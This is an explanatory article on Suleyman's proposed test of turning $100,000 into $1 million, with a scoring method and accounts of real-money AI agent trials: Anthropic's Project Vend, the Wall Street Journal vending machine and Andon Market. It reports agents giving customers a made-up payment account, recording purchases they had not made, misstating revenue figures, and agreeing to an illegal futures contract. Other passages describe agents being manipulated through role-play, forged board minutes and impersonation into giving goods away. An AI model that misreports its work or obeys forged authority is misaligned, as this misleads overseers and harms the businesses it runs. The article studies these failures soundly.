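# Real-money AI agents scored against the $100,000-to-$1 million test

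## What the test asks and how a result is scored

The modern Turing test is a proposed test of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a machine receives $100,000 and must turn it into $1 million within a few months, with little human help. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection AI who later became head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed it in 2023. It is named after the mathematician Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a machine could count as intelligent if people exchanging typed messages with it could not tell that it was a machine. Because the money must grow tenfold, "the tenfold test" is a plainer name for Suleyman's version.

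By 2023 chatbots had come close to passing Turing's test, and fluent conversation was no longer a good measure of what a system could get done. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposed measuring what a system could achieve in the world instead. He called systems that could pass "artificial capable intelligence" and placed them between the AI of the day and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a speculative machine that would match people at nearly everything. He chose a business task because so much business now happens on screens. He argued that an AI that could build a company through a browser could also do a large share of the work in the economy, help win elections or attack a rival's computer systems. He wanted a public conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone released such a system.

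Companies and researchers have since given AI systems real money to run shops, start businesses, trade and raise funds for charity. Few of these trials followed Suleyman's set-up. Andon Market, a street shop managed by an AI, received $100,000, but most trials began with far less, and they varied in length and in which jobs were left to people. Comparing them requires an exact definition of a pass and a scale for results that fall short of it.

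### What an agent is

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, an email account, a bank card or a trading account. The model only produces text. A surrounding program gives it a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes a request to use one, such as opening a supplier's web page. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model stops or somebody switches it off.

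A long run takes many cycles, and each costs money. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, by Bottleneck Labs, describes an agent that managed a small iPhone app business for 24 hours. The agent made 1,129 requests to its tools and took in 320.7 million tokens, the word fragments that models process and suppliers usually charge for. The token count is so high because a model typically rereads much of the record of its work at every step. This computation is an agent's main running cost.

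Agents of this kind were new when Suleyman wrote. He pointed to AutoGPT, a program that let a model chain tasks together, and LangChain, a toolkit for building software on top of language models. He thought agents still lacked hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large aim into goals and subgoals and fitting the pieces back together. They also lacked, in his view, a reliable memory that could draw on current data about things like components and logistics.

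### The instruction of July 2023

Suleyman described the test in an article in *MIT Technology Review* on 14 July 2023. The AI would receive $100,000 to invest and an instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". A retail web platform is an online marketplace where sellers list goods, and the instruction names Amazon in *The Coming Wave*, the book Suleyman published that autumn with Michael Bhaskar. The AI therefore has to make the money by selling a product to customers. Suleyman expected it to research and design that product, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A business plan and some advertising copy, which the models of 2023 could already write, would not be enough.

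He never said how many months "a few months" meant, and other people have set different limits. The founder and AI commentator Nina Schick gave the AI six months in a 2024 keynote, according to Analytics India Magazine's *AI to Generate $1 Million On its Own in 3-5 Years*. *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold Markets, allowed twelve months.

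The test defines the human role even more loosely. Suleyman asked for "minimal oversight", but he also wrote that a person would need to approve various points, open a bank account and sign documents. He did not limit the number of approvals or say what they could cover. An approval may be a formality, but someone who turns down four bad products and accepts the fifth has, in effect, chosen the product.

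In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours the week the book came out, Suleyman called the allowance for human oversight a "cheeky addition" but a very significant one. He said a person would register the company and manage the bank account. Managing the account involves much more control than opening it, because the manager can see and stop each payment.

The test can be read in two ways. In Suleyman's reading, which is the test as he wrote it, a human approves some steps, opens the bank account and signs contracts. The strict reading allows human help only with acts that the law reserves for people, and it counts every cost. People will still have to perform some of these acts as long as AI systems lack legal personhood, because an agent cannot own a bank account or be a party to a contract in its own name.

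The Manifold Markets question comes close to the strict reading. Its author let the AI hire people, including a designer, but required the AI to decide for itself whether the design was good enough to use. The system's owners could perform only the acts that the law requires of humans.

### Later wordings

Suleyman described the test without naming a dollar amount at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. Mok reported in *Google DeepMind cofounder says AI can act like an entrepreneur and inventor* (2024) that he asked whether an AI could act as an entrepreneur, a "mini" project manager and an inventor who markets, manufactures and sells a product for profit. Fell quoted nearly the same words in *3 tech pioneers on the biggest AI breakthroughs* (2024). Any profit, even one dollar, would satisfy this version if it is taken literally.

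The sums came up again in a December 2025 interview, Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep216 mustafa suleyman agi race transcript* (2025). Suleyman wondered aloud which model would be the first to make a million dollars, and agreed when a host supplied the starting figure of $100,000. The host called this a "10x return on investment", and Suleyman answered "Exactly". Neither mentioned a marketplace or a deadline at that point.

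A few weeks later he wrote the test out again in a post on X: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* reproduced the post, and *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reported it on 6 January 2026.

The 2026 wording is much broader than the 2023 wording. It adds a legality requirement but drops the retail platform, the deadline and any mention of a human. An agent that traded shares would have failed the 2023 test because it had no product, but it could pass the 2026 one. So could an agent that bought a fund and waited, since there is no deadline. It seems unlikely that Suleyman meant to allow this, since he still called the feat the modern Turing test, but his post was one line long and had no room for the conditions of a full article.

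Suleyman may also still have had a human supervisor in mind. When a host of the Moonshots Podcast asked whether solving science would be harder than the tenfold test, he said it would, partly because in business a person can oversee the AI, intervene and steer. He was talking at least partly about how such systems learn, so the remark does not show what help he would accept in a scored attempt.

### What "make $1 million" means

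The 2023 instruction to "make $1 million" does not specify whether the target is revenue, profit or the final balance. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* took it to mean a $1 million profit, and the Manifold Markets question requires net income of that size. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Co-Founder Wants the 'New Turing Test' to Be Based on How* has the AI making $1 million "on its initial investment", which also suggests profit. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* describes turning $100,000 of seed money into $1 million, which is a final balance.

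The $1 million target is fairly similar whether it means profit or final balance. An agent that starts with $100,000 needs a profit of $900,000 to end with $1 million, which is 10 times its starting money. A profit of $1 million would leave it with $1.1 million, or 11 times.

A business can take in $1 million in revenue without ending up with $1 million. A shop that starts with $100,000, sells $1 million of goods and keeps 10% after costs ends with $200,000. If it sells below cost, it can go broke on the same revenue. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest in which AIs start real businesses and compete on profit, one business had made four sales but lost $177.

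Final balance is the best of the three measures for scoring. It matches the 2026 wording, in which the agent must "turn" one sum into another. It also gives a simple ratio that works for any starting amount.

### Suleyman's forecasts

Suleyman has attached several dates to the test. They are easier to judge next to the amount of human help that each one assumed.

| When and where | Forecast | Human help assumed | Implied date |
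|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Suleyman's article | "as little as two years away" | Approves steps, opens account, signs | From July 2025 |
| Autumn 2023, *The Coming Wave* | Within the next year | "a few minor human interventions" | Autumn 2024 |
| Autumn 2023, *The Coming Wave* | Three to five years | None: "probably fully autonomously" | 2026 to 2028 |
| Autumn 2023, 80,000 Hours | Plausible in two years | Registers company, manages account | Autumn 2025 |
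| January 2024, Mok's report from Davos | Within five years | Not stated; no sums given | January 2029 |
| December 2025, Moonshots Podcast | Capable agents "in the next couple of years" | Not stated | About the end of 2027 |

The book's one-year forecast expired in 2024 and the two-year forecasts in 2025. At the end of 2025, Suleyman said that "agents don't really work yet", though he added that they were improving quickly. His forecast for full autonomy is still open, since its window began only in autumn 2026. His Davos forecast went further than the others because he also expected the ability to be cheap and widely available by then, perhaps even in open-source models. Fell gave a looser horizon of the next decade.

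The 2027 date attributed to Suleyman came from a host of the Moonshots Podcast, who took "the next couple of years" to mean 2027 and asked Suleyman to correct him if he had misunderstood. The host went straight on to a question about science, and Suleyman answered that question. *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, an article in Metatrends, the newsletter of another host, Peter Diamandis, later gave 2027 as Suleyman's prediction. The article also includes the phrase about a tenfold return in a quotation from Suleyman, but the transcript attributes it to a host.

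Other forecasts were similar. Schick said in 2024 that an AI could pass the test in three to five years. A small group of traders on Manifold Markets put the chance of a pass by August 2026 at 15%, under rules that allowed less human help than Suleyman's but more time.

### Six conditions for a pass

A result must meet six conditions to pass under the strict reading. Some are in Suleyman's text, and the strict reading adds or tightens the rest.

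| Condition | What Suleyman wrote | What the strict reading adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting money | $100,000, in 2023 and 2026 | Money added later comes off the result |
| A deadline | "A few months" in 2023; none in 2026 | An end date set in advance |
| No human decisions | Minimal oversight, with some human approvals | No approvals; people do only what the law reserves for them |
| Lawful and honest conduct | "Legally", in 2026 only | Honesty towards customers, suppliers and platforms |
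| Gains from selling or trading | Retail sales in 2023; any legal gain in 2026 | Gifts, grants and prizes do not count |
| Realised cash after running costs | Nothing | The whole condition |

Fixing the starting money stops an owner from hiding losses by paying the bills as they come in. Without a set end date, the owner could wait for a good week and end the test then. The Manifold Markets question allows twelve months, which is generous because Suleyman expected the task to take only a few months.

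The ban on human decisions is the largest departure from his text. A commenter on the engineering site Hackaday predicted that without such a ban, people would cheat by testing whether a human following an AI's instructions can make the money. An agent may still hire a photographer or an accountant, as any business owner would, if it judges their work and pays them from its funds.

The test has to require honesty as well as legality, because a seller can mislead customers or spam strangers without clearly breaking a law. Bottleneck Labs reports in the title of its article that its agent lied and spammed. Money made this way is also less secure, because customers can demand refunds and marketplaces can close a seller's account.

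Selling and trading both count as sources of gain because each needs a counterparty who expects something of value in return. Gifts don't count because a donor expects nothing in return, so a large gift is evidence of the donor's generosity and perhaps of the agent's persuasiveness. Under a strict reading of the 2023 article, trading would be excluded too, and only retail sales would count.

Suleyman did not discuss what the agent costs to operate, or whether property counts as money. Realised cash is money that the agent has received from sales and can spend. Paper value is the value of its holdings at the latest market price, even if nobody would buy them all at that price. Metatrends declared that an AI was already passing the test based on the paper value of a crypto wallet, but paper value is not proof of a pass if the test requires realised cash.

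### The multiple and the log score

Most trials fall well short of a pass, and a bare "fail" would hide the difference between a shop that doubled its money and one that lost everything. Two numbers record the distance. The multiple is the final cash after all costs, less any money added later, divided by the starting cash:

multiple = (final cash after all costs − money added later) ÷ starting cash

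An agent that starts with $100,000, receives another $50,000 halfway and finishes with $260,000 has a multiple of (260,000 − 50,000) ÷ 100,000, or 2.1. Passing requires a multiple of 10. The formula works badly when the later money is much larger than the opening sum, because it counts gains on the later money as gains on the opening sum. An agent that starts with $1,000, receives $99,000 the next day and finishes with $200,000 has a multiple of 101, although it has only doubled its money. Dividing the final balance by the total paid in, $100,000, is fairer in such a case.

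The log score is the base-10 logarithm of the multiple, the power to which 10 must be raised to give it:

log score = log₁₀(multiple)

An unchanged balance scores 0 and a tenfold gain scores 1. Doubling the money scores 0.30, halving it scores −0.30, and losing nine-tenths of it scores −1. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps represent equal percentage changes, which is how money grows when its owner reinvests it. A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to about $316,000 rather than $550,000, because an agent that has multiplied its money by 3.16 has to do so again to reach $1 million. The gap between a score and 1 measures the growth still needed, so an agent at 0.30 needs a further fivefold gain.

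An agent that ends with no money or in debt can't be scored on this scale, because zero and negative numbers have no ordinary logarithm. The right entry for such a result is "total loss", with the amount in dollars.

A run's score can depend on which costs are counted. Bottleneck Labs gave its agent $350.00 and reported a closing balance of $250.50, for a multiple of 0.72 and a log score of −0.15. The headline figure for the same run is a loss of $447, more than the agent started with. The two balances don't account for $347.50 of that loss. If that amount is a true cost of the business, the run was a total loss and has no log score.

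Whether computation is counted as a business expense can determine whether an agent passes. In a hypothetical case, an agent starts with $100,000 and has $1,040,000 in the bank after six months, with suppliers, advertising, marketplace fees and refunds all paid. The multiple is 10.4 and the log score is 1.02, so the agent passes. But the laboratory that runs the agent has also spent $60,000 of its own budget on computation. If that bill is charged to the business, the final cash falls to $980,000, the multiple to 9.8 and the log score to 0.99, and the agent fails by $20,000.

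Such a verdict depends on the price of computation at the time. Suleyman estimated on the Moonshots Podcast that the price of processing a token had fallen about 100-fold in two years. If it fell that far again, the bill in the example would shrink from $60,000 to $600 and the same run would pass. Human labour, stock and advertising have not fallen in price comparably, so the cost of computation should matter less over time, unless agents offset the savings by using more tokens to reason.

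### How fast the money has to grow

An agent that reinvests everything it earns needs a monthly growth rate of 10^(1/n) − 1 to multiply its money tenfold in n months.

| Deadline | Growth needed each month | Result of the same pace over a full year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 115% | 10,000-fold |
| 6 months | 47% | 100-fold |
| 12 months | 21% | 10-fold |

Suleyman's phrase "a few months" is vague enough to cover tasks of very different difficulty. The shortest deadline requires the agent to more than double its money every month, and even the longest requires a growth rate that few businesses sustain for a year. Two people who both accept his wording could therefore disagree about whether a given result was close.

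A retailer grows its money in rounds. It buys stock, waits for it to arrive, sells it, collects the proceeds and buys more. If each round returns 20% after all costs, a tenfold gain takes thirteen rounds, or one every two weeks to meet a six-month deadline. At 50% a round, it takes six rounds, or about one a month. Designing a product and having a factory make it could easily use up the first month.

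Suleyman seems to have had a quicker route in mind. He told 80,000 Hours that the AI could find a drop shipper, a supplier that sends goods straight to the customer. The seller holds no stock, so it can turn its money over much faster, but rivals can list the same goods and push the price down.

Deadlines also answer an early criticism. Hackaday's writer joked that, given enough time, a spreadsheet script could turn $100,000 into $1 million by picking mutual funds. At 7% a year, that would take about 34 years. The criticism does apply to the 2026 wording, which sets no time limit.

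The log score helps with trials that stop early. A one-month run with 10% growth scores 0.04, about half the 0.083 a month needed to pass in twelve months. Using a short run to forecast later growth is riskier, because the first customers may have been the organisers' friends, and demand in a small market can run out after a few good weeks.

### When the starting sum is small or zero

Some agents start with no money, so calculating a multiple would mean dividing by zero. For these agents, it is more useful to record the cash earned in dollars, the length of the run, the running cost, and whatever people provided in kind, such as an established social media account or an audience. If an agent with no capital takes in $2,000 from customers and its computation costs $500, it has made $1,500. Treating the $500 as an investment gives a fourfold return, but that figure measures how efficiently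 the agent used computation and isn't comparable to the multiples of agents that had capital to manage.

An agent that turns $1,000 into $10,000 has the same multiple of 10 and log score of 1 as one that turns $100,000 into $1 million, but the larger result takes far more work. If a product sells for $30 and leaves 30% after costs, the smaller gain of $9,000 needs 1,000 orders, or between five and six a day for six months. The larger gain of $900,000 needs 100,000 orders, or about 550 a day. One person with a spare room could pack the smaller number, and a single well-chosen listing might attract that many buyers. The larger number requires most of what Suleyman listed, including factories, logistics hubs, contracts and sustained marketing. Size also matters in trading, because a large order can push the price against the buyer, while a small one leaves it unchanged.

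Small stakes also make it affordable to run many trials and publish only the best. A person with $100,000 can run a hundred trials at $1,000 each, and in volatile markets some of them may pass by chance.

Starting with $100,000 is, on balance, harder for a retailer than starting with a small sum, because demand for any single product runs out. The larger sum does allow bulk discounts, makes it easier to survive a bad month, and reduces the effect of running costs. If an agent grows $1,000 to $10,500 but uses $3,000 of computation, its multiple drops from 10.5 to 7.5, whereas the same bill would take only 0.3% off a $1 million result. A tenfold result on a small sum meets the ratio but not Suleyman's starting condition, so a fair report gives the starting and final sums next to the score.

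### Whether a failure means anything

When the test first appeared, Hackaday wrote, "By that measure, most of us aren't intelligent, either." Few people could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, and nobody concludes that the rest cannot think. Hackaday also called the idea particularly capitalistic and pointed out that founders who have made a million often fail with their next company. Gizmodo asked whether a product that made the money would be any good or help anybody.

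Suleyman wrote that his test was meant to show only whether a machine can have a meaningful effect in the world, not whether it is intelligent as such. A machine could pass and still lack understanding, kindness or good taste, so the objection that the test doesn't measure those qualities is not a fair criticism. The objection that the test is too difficult still holds, because if nearly every competent person would fail it, an AI's failure cannot show that the AI is less competent than a person.

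A pass is stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose that one in a hundred skilled sellers would pass, and that an unskilled one would pass by luck once in ten thousand attempts. A failure is then almost no evidence either way, since skilled sellers fail 99% of the time and unskilled ones nearly always. A pass is strong evidence of skill, because it is a hundred times more likely from a skilled seller than from an unskilled one. These figures are invented, and the argument depends mainly on the rate of lucky passes. If luck produces passes more often, as it can in trading, or if thousands of agents try and only the winner reports, a single pass is much weaker evidence. Hackaday's question about how often the AI has to succeed is therefore a good one. On the invented figures, two independent passes would be ten thousand times more likely from a skilled seller than from an unskilled one.

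A failing result is also more informative than the objection suggests, as long as somebody records the score. People normally fail to reach a score of 10, but losing half the money in a month while running a simple shop is a poor result by ordinary standards, and many shopkeepers do better. Testing a group of experienced sellers with the same money, tools and deadline would show what the ordinary standard is.

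Market competition also limits what we can conclude from a failure. One of Hackaday's readers argued that if an easy tenfold investment existed, one of the humans involved would take it for himself. A manufacturer who sees a product selling fast can sell it directly, and rival sellers can copy it within weeks. Competition would increase as agents improved, because many of them would find the same opportunities at once and compete the profit away. An agent competing with thousands of equally capable agents could therefore fail the tenfold test, even if the same skills would have let it pass easily a few years earlier.

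## Office vending shops run by Claude

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic put one of its Claude models in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI agents and had earlier built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. They later extended the project to other offices. The agent used real money, but it began with about $1,000, a hundredth of the sum in Suleyman's test.

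### How the first shop worked

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Project Vend* includes part of the agent's instructions, which told it to make a profit from popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius chose the stock, set the checkout prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web and chat with customers on Slack. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once.

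Claudius had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and requesting physical help, but the tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs secretly acted as the wholesaler, and its employees restocked the office shelves for an hourly fee. Claudius did find real suppliers online, including two sellers of Dutch goods when a customer asked for a brand of chocolate milk. But it never had to negotiate with them, and Suleyman's test requires an AI to negotiate contracts.

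The run lasted from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder. Anthropic charted the shop's value but did not state the closing figure in its text. The best source for that figure is TIME, which saw the research before publication and reported that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. That gives a multiple of about 0.80 and a log score of −0.10. Reading the chart's final value as $770 would give −0.11, so the uncertainty hardly affects the score.

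A bigger problem is that net worth can include unsold stock, while the strict reading counts only cash. Anthropic also didn't say how much the model cost to run. The strict multiple is probably below 0.80.

### Why the first shop lost money

Sales of tungsten cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of the very dense metal, and others joined in. TIME reported that Claudius ordered about 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss because it had quoted prices without checking what they cost. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* that cube sales on one day in April cut the shop's net worth by 17%. If the shop was then worth close to $1,000, it lost about $170 that day, most of the loss for the whole run.

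Customers also talked Claudius into discounts, often by arguing that it was unfair for a colleague to have a code when they did not. In a company video transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, one employee recalls persuading Claudius that he was a "legal influencer" and getting a code for his followers. When a customer mentioned the code after buying something expensive, Claudius gave the supposed influencer a free tungsten cube. Other employees then claimed to be influencers too.

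Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees. One of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, which meant the discount was a price cut for nearly everyone. A drink that costs the shop $2.25 and sells for $3.00 makes no profit at 25% off. Claudius agreed with the employee and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Accepting would have earned $85 before delivery costs, about two-fifths of what the shop lost over the whole run. Claudius kept selling Coke Zero for $3.00 beside a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.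 For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

On 31 March Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This episode, the best known of the run, had no reported effect on the shop's accounts.

Anthropic blamed the losses partly on missing tools and partly on the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too quick to grant requests. Better tools could fix the first problem fairly easily, but the second is harder because a shopkeeper has to refuse some of the people it is trying to please.

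### Changes in phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published on 18 December, describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It also had software for tracking customers and orders.

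When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the cost and delivery time before quoting either. Anthropic considered this one of the most useful changes. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became realistic.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, served as chief executive, setting sales targets and ruling on requests for lenient treatment of customers. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash refused more than a hundred of these requests and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, so the two shared many weaknesses.

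A third agent, Clothius, was more useful. It designed and ordered custom merchandise so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Its branded stress ball was the most popular custom product and had a profit margin above 40%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, although hats with the shop's name sold at a 50% loss. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought to engrave them. Under the strict reading, the shop's use of that machine would count as an expense.

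Anthropic made many of these changes while switching models, so its results do not separate the effect of better models from that of better tools.

### What is known about profit

The Decoder describes a chart of weekly results showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. In Anthropic's video, an employee says the second part of the experiment made "a modest amount of money". Neither source gives a dollar total.

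The most precise figures come from a message that Cash sent to Claudius. Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20, or 17.7% of the $15,000 third-quarter target, and congratulated Claudius on taking $408.75 that day. These are sales figures, and the message omits the cost of the goods. Cash also gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when the correct figure is $12,350.80. In another message Cash claimed an "infinite pipeline" of business, so its figures are a poor substitute for accounts.

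A shop's multiple depends on its starting capital as well as its profits. Earning $100 a week for ten weeks gives a multiple of 2 on $1,000 but only 1.1 on $10,000. Anthropic did not publish an opening balance for phase two, and it says there was no clean break between the phases. The spring losses might also have to be subtracted from the autumn profits. Phase two therefore has no score, though it was clearly an improvement on phase one.

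### The Wall Street Journal's machine

Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of tricking Claudius by late 2025, so the company invited outsiders to try. In mid-November it installed a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where Claudius again started with $1,000. The Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the next three weeks. The reporter Joanna Stern received the deliveries, stocked the machine and logged its contents. The newsroom's first version of Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7 and needed a human to approve each purchase.

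Claudius was strict while only a handful of people could message it. Then the newspaper let nearly 70 journalists message it. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour period in which everything would be free. When another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, it set every price to zero. It also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away.

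The second version used Sonnet 4.5, had Cash as chief executive and could place orders of up to $80 without approval. It resisted for a while, but then a reporter produced a forged document and forged board minutes that suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius warned Cash that the minutes looked fabricated, but Cash eventually accepted them, and everything became free again.

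The newspaper's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, but its article describes Claudius as "more than $1,000 in the red" before the newspaper returned the PlayStation. The refund may explain the difference. At its lowest point, the shop had lost more than its starting $1,000, which counts as a total loss. If the final loss was only in the hundreds, some of the starting money was left. However, total loss is the safer entry because the article also calls the business bankrupt and gives no closing balance.

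Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius had lost track of its goals as its record of conversations filled up. Few shops face dozens of journalists competing to fool the manager, so the shop's financial loss overstates what would happen with ordinary customers. It is still useful evidence about agents open to the public, because a successful trick can spread quickly.

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a 2026 trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent resisted a similar trick, rejecting a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event.

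### How much people helped

In phase two, Anthropic did not let Claudius make payments itself, so that a human would check each purchase. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* reports that employees also stepped in when Claudius got stuck. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When Claudius announced that customers had elected an employee named Mihir as chief executive, the project's overseers had to restore Cash to the job.

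Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes cases in which people prevented larger losses at its office machines, which ran on models from several companies. During one promotion, an agent sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent estimated that it had taken $40 for orders that would cost about $493,345 to fill. It cancelled orders only after a customer questioned the finances and it asked Andon Labs for guidance. In another case, people impersonated an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a human had to make the final purchase.

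The two readings of the tenfold test treat this help differently.

| Human act | Suleyman's reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Approving purchases | Allowed | Fails |
| Acting as the wholesaler | Doubtful, since dealing with suppliers is part of the AI's work | Fails |
| Restocking | Allowed, since he expected people to handle goods | Fails as arranged here |
| Stopping or undoing bad deals | Allowed at an approval step, but frequent rescue is more than minimal oversight | Fails |

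Restocking is the hardest part to judge. Under the strict reading, an agent may hire and pay workers. Claudius had an hourly rate for Andon Labs' labour, but its email tool could not reach a competing firm. Anthropic staff stocked the New York and London machines, and Stern stocked the newspaper's. Nobody reported charging the shop for that work.

Purchase approval matters more because a veto on spending can prevent the worst losses, though it did not always do so. The newspaper's machine still required human approval when the PlayStation arrived, so presumably somebody approved the purchase. The later version, with its $80 limit, came closer to the strict reading.

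None of the three runs passes under either reading, because none came close to a tenfold return.

| Measure | Phase one | Phase two | Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $1,000 | Not published | $1,000 |
| Length | Five weeks | Several months, with no fixed end | Three weeks |
| Human decisions | Andon Labs filled the orders | People checked purchases and undid mistakes | Purchase approval at first, then only above $80 |
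| Honesty and legality | Gave customers a made-up payment account | Agreed to an illegal contract, which an employee stopped | Told a customer it had left cash for her |
| Result | Just under $800 in net worth | Modest profit | More than $1,000 in the red at worst |
| Multiple | About 0.80 | Unknown | Zero or below at worst |
| Log score | −0.10 | None | None (total loss) |

### How much an office can buy

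Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, explained the choice of a vending business in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*. He said a vending machine in a good location gets passing customers even under a bad manager, while a new online shop may get none. He also thought any adult could run a vending machine. But an office has a fixed number of people, which limits sales.

Cash's rules for Claudius included a minimum margin of 50%. At that margin, a tenfold return on $1,000 would take $18,000 in sales, before paying for labour or computation. By late August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and total sales of just over $14,000, or about $28 a user and $2,000 a machine. If each machine had started with $1,000 and kept half of its sales as profit, it would have doubled its money, for a log score of 0.30.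 That estimate is generous, since some customers bought only because the prices were too low. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit by then, even with regular help from staff.

A very good manager might still achieve a tenfold return on $1,000. Meeting Cash's target of $15,000 in sales in a quarter would have produced $7,500 of profit at a 50% margin, turning $1,000 into $8,500. A second quarter like it would have raised the total to $16,000. The difficulty would be finding enough to sell, since employees who already have items such as tungsten cubes and branded stress balls have little reason to buy more.

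An office shop could not pass starting with $100,000, because it would need $1.8 million of sales at the same margin. With 500 customers, each would have to spend $3,600 in a few months. The manager could not invest most of the starting money, because the first shop had room for only about 30 of each product. A profit of $9,000, enough for a pass on $1,000, would give a multiple of only 1.09 on $100,000.

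The shop would have had the same few hundred customers under any manager, which helps explain how an agent could run it well and still fall far short of the test. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other co-founder, told Fortune in June 2026 that the office machine was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". After a year, he doubted that humans could do much better. He gave no profit figures, and Anthropic's account of phase two is less favorable.

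Getting past this limit requires opening more sites. Project Vend expanded to three cities, but Andon Labs built the machines, and neither company has said that the shop's profits paid for them. Andon Labs has since given its agents larger premises, including a street shop and a café, where customers are not limited to one company's staff.

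## A street shop and a café managed by AI

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm and put an AI agent in charge of each. The shop, Andon Market, comes close to Suleyman's starting terms because its agent, Luna, received $100,000. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude and started with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and received about $21,000. Both businesses have lost money, and the shop's published balance probably excludes some of its largest costs.

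### Luna's starting terms

Andon Labs took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month in Cow Hollow, an upscale shopping district, and obtained the permits. It then gave Luna a $100,000 budget, according to a Bloomberg report that Accounting Today republished as *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes Lukas Petersson as saying Luna had no direction on what the store should be, beyond the spending limit and an order to turn a profit.

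Suleyman's 2023 test involved an online marketplace, where a seller needs no premises. Luna could choose the goods, but Andon Labs had already committed it to a physical shop. The lease will cost $270,000 over three years, 2.7 times the amount Luna could invest. Luna also had no deadline. SFist (2026) reported that the founders did not expect the business to be lucrative. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called that unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

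Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed candidates and hired two people to run the shop floor. It offered one of them $21 an hour, and he bargained it up to $24. Some candidates did not know they were talking to an AI. When one remarked that Luna's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

Reported opening dates range from 1 April (Pirate Wires) to 10 April (Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*). Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day.

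### What the shop sold

Luna set up a general boutique selling books, games, candles, art prints and snacks. A New York Times reporter, quoted by the Retail Owners Institute, found empty front windows, no sign, four copies of a book about mushrooms and candles "in all shapes, sizes and smells". Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers and listed them as merchandise, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*. Luna spent $700 on prints of its own art and often reordered products that were not selling.

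Some of Luna's pricing was sensible. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it bought tungsten cubes for $162 and sold them for $225, a margin of 28%. Claudius had sold most of its cubes at a loss. Luna was aiming for an average margin in the mid-30s across the store.

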